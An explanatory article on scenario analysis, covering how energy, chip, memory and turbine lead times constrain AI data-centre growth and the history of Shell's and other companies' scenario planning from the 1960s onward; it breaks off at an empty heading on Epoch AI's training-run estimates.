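# Scenario analysis of AI growth under energy, chip and data constraints

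## What scenario analysis is and how physical limits enter it

Scenario analysis is a method of planning for an uncertain future. Analysts describe several different futures instead of predicting one, work out what each would involve, and ask how a decision would fare in all of them. Planners have used the method for more than half a century, first in defence and the oil industry and later in climate policy and finance. In the 2020s researchers, companies and public agencies began applying it to artificial intelligence, to describe how capable AI systems might become and how soon.

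Developers train and run AI systems in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips, and the biggest draw as much power as a city. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and gas. The growth of AI therefore depends partly on how fast other industries can deliver chips, cables and power plants, and studies of AI's future differ widely in how they handle this dependence.

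### Scenarios, forecasts and sensitivity cases

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, presented alongside others and usually without a probability. Consistency is the hardest requirement to meet. An account in which data centres triple their electricity use by 2030, while nobody builds a power plant or cuts consumption elsewhere, is not consistent, however plausible the rest is.

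A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability or a range, such as "Data centres will use between 800 and 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2030, with 80% confidence." Anyone can check that forecast in 2031. A scenario is harder to evaluate because its author never claimed it would happen, so a different outcome doesn't refute it by itself. That is a fair feature of the method, but it also makes weak work harder to detect.

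A sensitivity case reruns a model with a few assumptions changed to show how much the result depends on them. The IEA's data-centre work includes three, alongside a central projection called the Base Case. Its High Efficiency Case keeps roughly the same constraints as the Base Case but assumes faster efficiency gains in hardware, software and buildings. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that these gains make data-centre electricity use in 2035 more than 15% lower.

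Specialists don't use these terms consistently. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found that scholars agree scenarios are useful but admit to considerable confusion about what one is. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. It counts a forecast with sensitivity testing as a kind of scenario because many practitioners use the word that way, though early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have objected. There is good reason to side with Kahn and Wiener, because readers can judge a forecast by its number, and calling it a scenario makes it unclear whether anyone endorses that number.

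The other two questions correspond to exploratory and normative scenarios. An exploratory scenario starts from present conditions and follows them to see what could happen, while a normative scenario starts from a goal and works back to what must happen to reach it. Shell, the oil company whose planners made scenario analysis famous in business, published two exploratory scenarios in 2026, Surge and Archipelagos, and a normative one, Horizon, which assumes that society tries to hold warming to 1.5°C. In the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios are likewise exploratory, while the Net Zero Emissions scenario is normative, with a climate target as its goal.

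Physical limits play different roles in the two types of scenario. In an exploratory scenario, a shortage of electrical transformers slows growth, whereas a normative scenario sets out how many transformers are needed by a given year to meet its goal. Shell says its Horizon scenario rests on what is technically possible and "not necessarily plausible", so its numbers are not expectations.

### From the chip machine to the power plant

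An AI data centre depends on two supply chains, one for chips and one for electricity. Each link in these chains has a lead time, the time between deciding to build something and being able to use it.

The chip supply chain begins with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In October 2026 ASML told investors that it could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, even after raising capacity by 30% each year. According to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026), many new orders were for 2028, which suggests a wait of about two years, and some customers already wanted to order for 2030. The first phase of ASML's new site will not open until 2029.

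The machines go into chip factories, or fabs. The most important belong to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, told analysts in 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full output, with "no shortcuts" (quoted by SemiWiki). A fab that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. The plants that matter for AI in this decade are those already under way. Wei said in October that there were nearly 20 such projects, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives starting dates in 2027 and 2028 for three of them.

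A processor is little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. The IEA expects the current HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's 2026 findings, reports that the lead time for high-end memory is one to two years and that manufacturers are wary of building many new factories.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one AI chip. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large processor dies with eight memory stacks. Packaging is also in short supply, but it can grow faster than the other links in the chain. Fab capacity, by comparison, can't double in a year unless expansion is already under way. Packaging tools now take up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.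 The article also cites industry estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity will grow from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to a target of 227,000 in 2027.

Server makers mount the finished chips in racks. They can't ship servers faster than they receive processors and memory, so the wait for a server is at least as long as the wait for its scarcest part.

Electricity infrastructure can take longer to build than the data centres it supplies. The IEA estimates that a company can have a data centre running in two to three years. Transformers alone take about as long, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA reported in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

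This is why a data centre can stand finished with no power. The developer needs permission for one building on a site it controls, while the grid company may have to study the effect on its network, order transformers, and route a line across land that belongs to many other people. If both start work in January 2027, the building will be ready between January 2029 and January 2030, and the line between January 2031 and January 2035, a gap of one to six years. A site with spare grid capacity nearby avoids most of this delay, so developers look for such sites, but the supply is limited. More than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

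Turbines are the scarce component in new gas power plants, and estimates of the wait for one vary a good deal. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average at about two years in 2021 and almost five in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). By November 2026 a Wood Mackenzie analyst spoke of six years in the United States, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*, a German-language report on the turbine market. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has cited waits of up to seven years. The estimates differ partly because some are averages and others are worst cases, and because some count the time until the turbine is delivered and others the time until the plant first produces electricity. In March 2026 Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that a plant whose turbine was ordered that day would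 first produce electricity in 2031. GE Vernova's order book is consistent with his estimate. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company, one of the three dominant makers, was taking reservations for 2031 by July.

### Two conversions

Writers on AI and energy switch between units of power and units of energy, often without warning. A gigawatt measures power at a moment and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh. Hence:

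annual TWh = GW × 8.76 × average load

Most errors in estimating electricity use come from average load, the share of full capacity that a site draws over the year. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres whose capacity had reached 17 GW by September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). They would use 149 TWh a year at full load, but only 89 TWh at 60%. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first, so multiplying announced gigawatts by 8.76 without adjusting for load overestimates electricity use. Dividing annual use in TWh by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts, so the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for all data centres in 2025 corresponds to 55 GW.

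The second conversion concerns compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and for a training run:

training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run needs 0.15 GW of power and uses 0.36 TWh of energy. An analyst can combine the two formulas to convert a limit on power into a limit on training compute.

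### The lowest ceiling

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many gigawatts of AI data centres can start up in one year. There are enough chips for 10 GW, builders can finish 12 GW, and the electricity system can connect and power 6 GW. A data centre needs all three, so only 6 GW can start up. Power is the binding constraint, meaning the limit reached first.

| GW in one year | Chips | Buildings | Power | Result |
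|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Chip supply doubles | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Power supply doubles | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Doubling the supply of chips adds no capacity. Doubling the supply of power adds 4 GW rather than 6, because chips then become the binding constraint. An analysis that models one limit carefully but ignores the others can therefore get the result wrong even if it is right about that limit.

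Ceilings are always uncertain, so an analyst who takes the best guess for each one and picks the lowest will tend to overestimate growth. If two independent ceilings are each equally likely to be 6 GW or 10 GW, each averages 8 GW. But growth reaches 10 GW only if both are high, which happens one time in four, so the expected result is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 GW. The overestimate tends to grow with the number of independent ceilings. An analyst can also underestimate growth by ignoring how the ceilings move relative to each other. A more efficient chip does more computation with the same 6 GW, so a fixed limit on power is a less strict limit on compute.

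### Stocks, delayed flows and costs

Limits also differ in how they behave over time, and three kinds matter for AI.

The stock of text that people have already written is fixed. Training does not use it up, since developers can train on the same text again, but a single run could eventually need more text than exists. If the largest training set doubles every year, finding twice as much text delays the shortage by only one year.

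Chips and grid connections are delayed flows, meaning that this year's supply reflects decisions made several years ago and more money today mostly changes supply after the lead time has passed. For example, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), ASML had planned to make 110 EUV machines a year by 2028 and was looking at perhaps a dozen more, about 11% extra, even though demand was far higher. The head of Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa told S&P Global in mid-2026 that the bottleneck for turbines was supply-chain capacity, "not the demand or the capital". Supply does grow eventually, and the investment bank Jefferies expects turbine makers to go from 60–70 GW a year to 111 GW by 2030, though it puts demand at 129 GW, cash.ch reports.

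On-site generation is the standard example of a cost, meaning a limit that money can overcome. A developer who can't wait for a grid connection builds a private gas plant next to the data centre. The IEA calculates that reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre draws, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of plant. At the $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt that cash.ch reports for new turbines, the plant would cost between $2.6 billion and $4.3 billion. A company racing its competitors may accept that expense to start earlier.

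But a private plant needs turbines too. Buyers have turned to smaller models, which take 18 to 36 months to deliver, and to second-hand machines and converted jet engines. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, ordered 13 engine-based turbines with a combined capacity of 650 megawatts in April 2026. One buyer can get turbines sooner this way, but they can't all do so, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster at scale. The turbine shortage may look like a cost to a single firm, but a scenario about the whole industry should treat it as a delayed flow.

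Some limits that seem physical are regulations about who may connect to the grid and when. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection terms could let networks take up to 1,600 of the 2,500 GW in the queues in the near term.

### Four ways to treat a limit

A scenario exercise can treat a limit in four ways, and the toy example shows how much the results depend on the choice. Suppose demand for new data centres is 4 GW in the first year, 8 GW in the second and 16 GW in the third, with the same yearly ceilings as before: 10 GW for chips, 12 GW for buildings and 6 GW for power.

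**The analyst can leave the limit out**, add up demand and report 28 GW. This is defensible if the limit is far above any value in the exercise, or if the exercise is about something else. But readers can't tell whether the analyst checked the limit and dismissed it or never considered it.

**An analyst can compare the result with a ceiling afterwards.** The analyst still projects 28 GW, then notes that the second and third years exceed what the power system can supply. Epoch AI, a research group, did this when it compared the trend in training runs with ceilings for 2030. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA similarly compares planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland with the peak demand that local grids can support, and concludes that "not all" of them will be built. Such a comparison shows that a projection is too high, but not what would happen instead.

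**The limit can slow growth inside the calculation.** The model now adds 4, 6 and 6 GW, for a total of 16 GW. The IEA's data-centre model is an example of this approach, since its main input is industry projections of server shipments that already allow for supply constraints. This approach gives a usable number, but it can hide the limit's effect, because outsiders can't see how much growth the limit removed unless the modellers publish a run without it.

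**A physical limit can be what differs between scenarios.** In one scenario, power stays at 6 GW a year and 16 GW is built in total. In another, grid reform doubles the available power from the second year, so 4, 8 and 10 GW are built, 22 GW in total, with chips limiting the third year. The difference shows a planner that the reform would add 6 GW. This works only if nothing else changes between the scenarios, and in practice something usually does. The IEA's Lift-Off Case has a more resilient supply chain than its Base Case, and its Headwinds Case has a tighter one. But AI adoption is also faster in Lift-Off and slower in Headwinds, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between them comes from supply.

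The IEA's work shows that one organisation can use several treatments at once. The labels apply to each limit separately, so an exercise may model electricity in detail, check chips against a ceiling, and leave data out.

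## How Shell and other companies came to plan with scenarios

In the 1950s Herman Kahn wrote scenarios about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served mainly the US Air Force. He had no record of past nuclear wars to calculate from, so he described in detail how one might start and spread, and what a government could do at each stage. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and formed the Hudson Institute, which sold the same kind of thinking to companies. According to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history of British energy policy in the 1970s, Shell was an early client.

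French planners around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar practice at about the same time. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, explain that the Americans tended to assign probabilities to outcomes, while the French focused on what ought to happen. Shell's planners required only that a scenario be plausible. Wilkinson once worked on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers was a Shell executive. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation, so their account is well informed, and also sympathetic to the method.

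### Forecasts that worked until the world changed

In 1965 Shell introduced a computer system called the Unified Planning Machinery. It covered the oil business from the well to the petrol station and produced plans for six years ahead, with the first year in detail and the rest in outline. The system assumed that business would go on growing much as before, and for several years it did. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, calls such forecasts dangerous because they are so often right that managers come to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail when a warning is most needed. Shell's executives also found six years too short, since an oil company commits to new projects long before they start up.

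That same year Jimmy Davidson, who headed economics and planning in the exploration division, asked a company veteran named Ted Newland to study the long term. Newland had flown for the RAF and run Shell's operations in Nigeria. He later recalled sitting in a cubicle on the 18th floor with little guidance beyond being told to think about the future. His report on the year 2000 estimated that the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by then. Newland doubted that the industry could supply that much without provoking conflict over who controlled the oil.

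The estimate was far too high. The whole world used about 77 million barrels a day in 2000, partly because the price increases of the 1970s led people to use less. But Newland was still right that demand couldn't keep growing at its old rate.

Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, ran an early trial of scenarios. Two things were uncertain in France: how much natural gas would be available, and whether the government would open up an oil market that favoured national companies. Two possibilities for each gave four scenarios. They were little help, because each implied a different strategy and they gave no reason to choose one over another. Wack came to think that most corporate scenarios have the same fault, in that they put numbers on uncertainties everyone already knows about.

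Meanwhile a dozen of Shell's largest companies and business sectors looked 15 years ahead, and their findings agreed with Newland's. Spare production capacity would soon disappear, and buyers would depend on the Persian Gulf for any extra oil. The Gulf states would probably not let output rise as far as the forecasts required.

Shell's expectations about oil prices barely moved. Michael Jefferson, who joined the company as chief economist in January 1974, later reviewed the early documents. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he reports that Shell, in a study of January 1971, apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985.

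### Four scenarios and no decision

Wack moved to London in 1971 to work with Newland in Group Planning, Shell's central planning department. Their team's first set for top management had four scenarios. In one, existing trends continued without surprises. In another, oil-exporting governments tripled their tax on each barrel and the world economy slowed. In a third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, demand shifted from oil to coal and nuclear power. Each scenario was internally consistent and included figures, but the managers could not tell what to do about any of them.

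Wack did not attribute this to a fear of uncertainty, since these managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration that might find nothing. But when deciding whether to drill, experienced managers could base their judgment on geological theory, survey data and comparable fields elsewhere. The 1971 scenarios only described four futures, without explaining what would lead to each. Wack later regarded them as a step toward understanding the oil system, but of no value as a planning tool.

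### Why the exporters would hold back

For the next round, the planners studied the people who would make the decisions, starting with the governments of the exporting countries, and asked what each would want.

Iran had large reserves and a long list of things to spend money on. The planners expected oil discoveries there to exceed production for about five years and then fall below it. In all four of the 1971 scenarios, the number of years Iran's reserves would last fell quickly. A government in that position would eventually try to get more money for each barrel instead of selling more barrels. Wack wrote that this required no hostility to the West: "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way."

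Saudi Arabia had more oil and fewer people. Oil companies assumed it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. In most of the scenarios, that output would have earned the government more than it could usefully spend, and the surplus would have lost value in foreign banks through inflation and devaluation. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, said publicly in 1972 that leaving crude in the ground would be far more profitable than banking the proceeds.

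Suppose, to simplify, that a government can usefully spend $4 billion a year. At $2 a barrel it must sell 2 billion barrels, or about 5.5 million a day. At $4 it needs to sell only half as many. Higher prices normally increase supply, but here they give the seller a reason to produce less. Wack called this negative supply elasticity and expected it to last for a number of years.

The planners then compared the exporters' oil reserves and their capacity to absorb revenue. They found no country with plenty of both. Indonesia, with its large population, could have spent almost any amount but had too little oil. Wack thought supply might have grown as the forecasts assumed if Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's reserves.

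World oil imports had grown for years by about 1 million barrels a day annually, and then by about 2 million, but the planners expected a much larger annual increase from the mid-1970s. American oil production had peaked, and price regulation had stopped the growth of natural gas. Mining companies were not opening new coal mines because everyone expected nuclear power to replace coal, but the nuclear plants were late. Imported oil had to fill the gap. Japan's oil demand was also growing by about 20% a year, and its economy by 11% or 12%.

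Wack called facts like these "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet arrived. He explained the idea with the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin, the flood will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, and Allahabad and Benares some days after that. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict the flood. In the oil market, the equivalents of the rain were growing import needs, exporters with no motive to meet them, and substitutes that would not be ready until the 1980s even with a crash programme. The date of the crisis, the size of the price rise and the reaction of governments remained uncertain.

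The word "predetermined" is a little too strong for part of this, because analysts have to infer a government's motives, whereas a lead time is close to a physical fact. Wack said that production would be constrained for political reasons and not by "a real shortage of oil". That limit differed from a shortage of transformers or memory chips because the people who imposed it could also lift it.

### Three miracles

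In September 1972 Wack's team presented six new scenarios in two families. The A family assumed that supply would be disrupted around 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate their tax agreement with the oil companies. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Supply is disrupted, and private companies deal with it |
| A2 | Supply is disrupted, and governments step in |
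| A3 | Supply is disrupted, nobody finds a solution, and an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | Ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Everyone makes sensible concessions and the world muddles through |
| B3 | Supply grows enough to meet all demand |

B3 was the future most of Shell's managers already expected, in which the company would keep drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers. The planners worked out what else would have to be true for it to happen, and Wack called these conditions three miracles.

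The first was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province about a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that B3 required by 1985, and the scenario depended on all of them succeeding. If the provinces were independent, the chance that even four would all succeed would be 0.3⁴, which is less than 1%. Saudi Arabia would also have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million.

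The second miracle was political, since exporters with more money than they could spend would have to deplete their only valuable resource to suit their customers. The third was good luck. With production at full capacity and no reserve, supply would meet demand only if there were no wars in the region, no major accidents and no unexpected peaks in demand for more than a decade.

This technique is useful and takes little effort. Managers find it harder to dismiss a list of conditions that their own optimistic plan depends on than a gloomy scenario, which they can treat as one planner's opinion. This is especially true when the company's own geologists supplied the odds.

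The presentation partly persuaded top management, who extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies and decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. The planners then briefed the next layer of managers in long meetings that seemed to go well. Over the following months, the planners found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the briefings.

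### What changed in 1973

Wack concluded that he should have focused on changing how managers pictured their business instead of on producing a good document. Every manager has a mental model of the world and chooses among the actions that make sense within it. A report that contradicts that model may not change any investments, even if it is accurate, well argued and popular.

In the 1973 scenarios, the planners therefore put the disruption into the "surprise-free" scenario, which everybody was supposed to take as the starting point, instead of treating it as one possibility among several. They dropped the B family. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late. Five years was roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and fifteen the time needed to pay it off. Managers who still hoped for delay could use these scenarios to work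 out how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

They also spelled out the consequences for each part of the company. Managers in exploration and production learned that they were about to lose most of their concessions. Refining and marketing managers learned that their industry was about to enter a period of low growth, when a year or two of rising demand would no longer make up for investing too early. The national companies learned that the shock would affect each country differently and that they would have to respond on their own.

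In the second of his two articles called *Scenarios* (1985), Wack describes telling a futurist that the six scenarios he had presented were "impenetrable". He was equally critical of his own 1972 set, which he thought had too many scenarios and no proper names. Shell moved to three scenarios in the mid-1970s, then found that managers chose the middle one as a best guess. Two became the norm from 1989.

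In October 1973, after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab exporters cut production and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Wack wrote that these events convinced any managers who still had doubts, so it is impossible to say how many the redesigned scenarios would have persuaded on their own. The 1972 scenarios had persuaded a third of their audience after months in a calm market, but the 1973 scenarios were never tested under the same conditions.

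The forecast was partly right. Wack expected a crisis around 1975, about two years later than it came. His explanation of why the market was vulnerable held up well, although a war triggered the crisis, not the exporters' budget calculations. The scenario prices were much too low. Jefferson found that the highest price in the scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel, and a year later the official price of Gulf crude was above $11. He also recalls privately telling Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, but that recollection dates from half a century later.

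### What Shell did with the scenarios

In a book marking forty years of its scenario planning, Shell (2013) claimed financial gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries and other installations that it sold or decided not to replace. Jefferson also recalls that the scenario team had a major influence on refining and chemicals, mainly by curbing unfounded optimism about heavy investment. When Shell's chemicals planners saw sales recover in 1975 and considered a large expansion, he persuaded them that customers were only restocking.

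The same scenarios also helped lead Shell to make an expensive mistake. The early sets suggested that higher oil prices would bring coal and nuclear power into use sooner, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had designed a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Davidson later said that the work of Newland and his colleagues had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's stake.

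Lead times explain much of this failure. Some people at Shell had pointed out as early as 1971 that nuclear plants take a long time to build and are hard to connect to the grid. The scenario team still expected nuclear output to triple by 1980, and did not conclude until its June 1978 scenario book that long lead times ruled out any significant advance. The planners had thought much harder about the limits on oil supply than about the limits on replacing oil.

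Wack and his colleagues also took their warnings to governments. Turnbull found that Shell's ideas reached Edward Heath's government in Britain, partly through former and seconded oil-company employees, and shaped its early thinking about energy conservation. After a round of these discussions, however, Wack concluded that governments would react only once the crisis had happened.

### The price fall of the 1980s

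Popular accounts also credit Shell with foreseeing the second oil shock, which began with the Iranian revolution of 1979, but Jefferson says Wack and Newland missed it. The *Economist*, quoted in Mechanical Dolphin's *This is Wack*, wrote that Shell had anticipated two Arab oil shocks in the 1970s, though Iran is not an Arab country. Jefferson had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah would fall, but only one colleague on the team agreed. A scenario book of June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran.

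Jefferson adds that the two senior planners, whom he calls "incorrigible optimists", did not prepare soon enough for the later collapse in prices. Other parts of Shell did better. In April 1979 Jefferson moved to the company's European organisation in The Hague, which issued a scenario called Hard Times that November. It described a sharp rise in the oil price, a fall as recession reduced demand, and then a modest recovery. Group Planning in London published its own Hard Times scenario in March 1981.

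Two decisions fit this pattern. In 1981, senior managers in refining were pressing their planners for a case for expansion, and Jefferson used Hard Times to talk them out of it. That same year, during the Iran-Iraq war, other oil companies built up stocks in case supplies failed. Shell sold its excess oil before the glut became obvious and prices fell, according to the editors' introduction to Wack's first article. The introduction presents the sale as evidence for scenario planning but does not link it to a particular scenario. The refinery case is stronger evidence because Jefferson, who took part, names both the document and the plan it stopped, though he is also crediting himself.

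Wilkinson and Kupers found that Shell's top managers largely ignored the main global scenarios of the 1980s. Some veterans blamed planners who had stopped listening to executives, and others blamed scenarios that focused too much on the world and too little on energy. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, began by interviewing the company's leaders about their worries. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, held more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each.

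### How much of the success was due to scenarios?

Wilkinson and Kupers, two Shell insiders sympathetic to the method, write that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, although Shell is often credited with doing so. They think scenarios about a specific project or country led directly to better decisions, while global scenarios helped only indirectly.

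Shell was not the only company to foresee trouble before 1973. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, notes that BP had also foreseen, in a study, that action by OPEC, the exporters' organisation, would constrain supply. According to Turnbull, other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. If BP reached a similar conclusion by other means, scenarios were not necessary for reaching it. They may still have been better at getting people to act, as Wack claimed, but testing that would require comparing the two companies' investments in the years before the embargo.

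Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces much of the legend of Wack as the mystic who taught Shell to see the future to business publishing. Two articles by Shell insiders appeared before Wack's own, one by the planners Hans DuMoulin and John Eyre in 1979 and one by the managing director André Bénard in 1980. Both presented scenarios as a sensible way to think about oil supply and demand, and neither mentioned Wack. The legend took shape in 1989, when the journalist Art Kleiner wrote about Wack for a new business imprint. Kleiner then ghostwrote books for two other Shell planners. Several of the people who spread the story belonged to the Global Business Network, a consultancy that sold scenarios to companies and that former Shell planners had helped to found in 1987.

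Fosbrook goes further and questions whether the scenarios improved Shell's strategy or finances at all. Turnbull accepts much of the argument but replies that Wack's own papers show that his work influenced the company. Turnbull is probably right about this, since Jefferson and Davidson also remember particular decisions, and Davidson's example is unflattering to Shell. But evidence that the scenarios influenced decisions doesn't show that they were responsible for Shell's success. Nobody has weighed the savings from the refineries Shell avoided against the losses from its reactor business, then compared the result with that of a competitor that didn't use scenarios.

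The surviving evidence is biased. Wack's articles appeared twelve years after the embargo, and Jefferson's memoir appeared almost fifty years after it. Former members of the scenario team donated the main archive to Oxford. Shell paid the economic historians who wrote its official history, and Andersson criticises them for playing down the awkward parts.

Andersson offers a different explanation, arguing that Shell used scenarios to answer two claims about limited resources. *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business people, argued that finite resources would eventually halt economic expansion. OPEC was meanwhile claiming that oil was a limited resource and should be priced accordingly. In Andersson's account, Shell responded by describing attractive futures in which innovation and free markets carried the world past such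 limits. Her explanation fits the later material better than the early work, since the 1972 scenarios plainly described a supply constraint and their message to Shell's own managers was to stop expanding. Still, any company with something to sell has an interest in which futures the readers of its published scenarios find plausible.

Shell kept using scenarios, although it nearly closed the scenario team at least three times. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) argue that later scenarios had a deeper effect than the famous ones, even if they were less brilliant, because senior leaders felt ownership of them. Achieving that effect also took training and a redesign of the company's whole planning system. Numbers became more important too. The team built a model of the world energy system for its 2007 energy scenarios, but within a few years three major events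 did not fit it: the financial crisis of 2008, the American shale-gas boom, and Germany's decision to move faster to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Wilkinson and Kupers call the danger "model lock-in". The basic assumptions of a large model are hard to change, and its output looks authoritative. This danger is also relevant to the AI scenarios that Shell published in 2025 and 2026.

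### Other companies

General Electric used scenarios before Shell's became well known. In 1967 it started a Business Environment project, whose planners studied social and political change alongside markets and technology. Fosbrook observes that the company's market share still dropped steeply in the 1980s. The drop is little evidence of the scenarios' quality, since nobody knows what would have happened without them, but it does show that a company with a pioneering planning department can still run into trouble. Jack Welch, who became chief executive in 1981, cut the central planning staff heavily.

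The case closest to the problems of AI and electricity comes from Southern California Edison, a utility. After several long-range demand forecasts proved wrong, its planners replaced the single forecast in the 1980s with twelve scenarios, including an economic boom and a new oil crisis. The generating capacity Edison would need varied so much between them that no big power station made sense in all twelve. Starting a plant that takes ten years to build also meant relying on a guess about demand ten years away. Edison decided to favour resources it could add or cancel in small steps, such as conservation programmes and power bought from others.

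The South African mining company Anglo American hired Wack and Newland as advisers in the 1980s. Clem Sunter, one of its executives, turned the results into a public lecture that he gave all over the country. He described a "high road" of negotiation, leading to a political settlement and economic growth, and a "low road" of confrontation, leading to decline. The lecture influenced the debate about apartheid more than it influenced mining, though its effect is hard to separate from those of the sanctions, unrest and secret talks of the same years. A member of Shell's team helped with another South African scenario exercise in 1991, which Wilkinson and Kupers credit with focusing both the African National Congress and the De Klerk government on economic development.

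UPS, the American parcel company, ran a scenario exercise in 1997 that looked ten years ahead. At the time most of its business came from companies that shipped in bulk, but some of the scenarios described a world in which it would need to deal directly with households and very small firms. In 2001 UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of shops where such customers could send parcels. The purchase fits the scenarios well, but online shopping was pushing the whole industry the same way by then, so UPS might have made a similar move without them.

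### How many companies use scenarios

Robert Linneman and Harold Klein surveyed the largest American industrial companies in 1977 and again in 1981. Use of multiple scenarios rose sharply between the surveys, and most of the companies using them had started after the 1973 embargo. Forecasters had just been proved wrong, and Shell appeared to have an alternative.

Interest in scenarios weakened later in the 1980s, when oil became cheap again and many companies followed General Electric in cutting their planning staffs. Scenarios take months of senior people's time, and in a calm period they produce no visible benefit that would persuade a sceptical finance director.

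The attacks of 11 September 2001 revived scenario planning. The consultancy Bain, which regularly surveys companies about the management tools they use, reported in 2007 "an abrupt and sustained surge" in its use after the attacks. Use then fluctuated, and 65% of the companies Bain surveyed expected to use scenarios in 2011. Most of this work descended from Shell's. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report from the early 2000s that estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it examined drew on the Shell process.

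The pattern suggests that companies take up scenarios after a shock and lose interest when things settle down. This is backwards for a method meant to prepare them for surprises, but understandable, because a manager who has just lived through one discontinuity needs no persuading that another is possible. Wack saw this at Shell, where two years of presentations had not persuaded managers but the embargo did within weeks.

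Surveys of this kind count any company whose managers say they use scenarios, so a firm that cancels a refinery because of its scenarios counts the same as one that holds a workshop and files the report. René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz questioned 77 large companies in more depth and found that formal foresight work improved their capacity to notice change, interpret it and learn from it. But this was also a survey, and experiments that test whether scenarios change people's judgment provide stronger evidence.

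Even enthusiasts concede that acting on scenarios is harder than writing them. Kleiner, who helped make Wack famous, wrote in his strategy+business profile of him that most companies that create scenarios struggle to base decisions on them. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a review by a veteran futurist, found that scenarios influenced corporate decisions where the team that wrote them stayed together to carry out what it had learned. Few companies do this. The planners usually hand over a report and move on to the next one, and the managers who receive it still have to budget on the old assumptions.

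## Epoch AI's estimate of how large training runs can be by 2030

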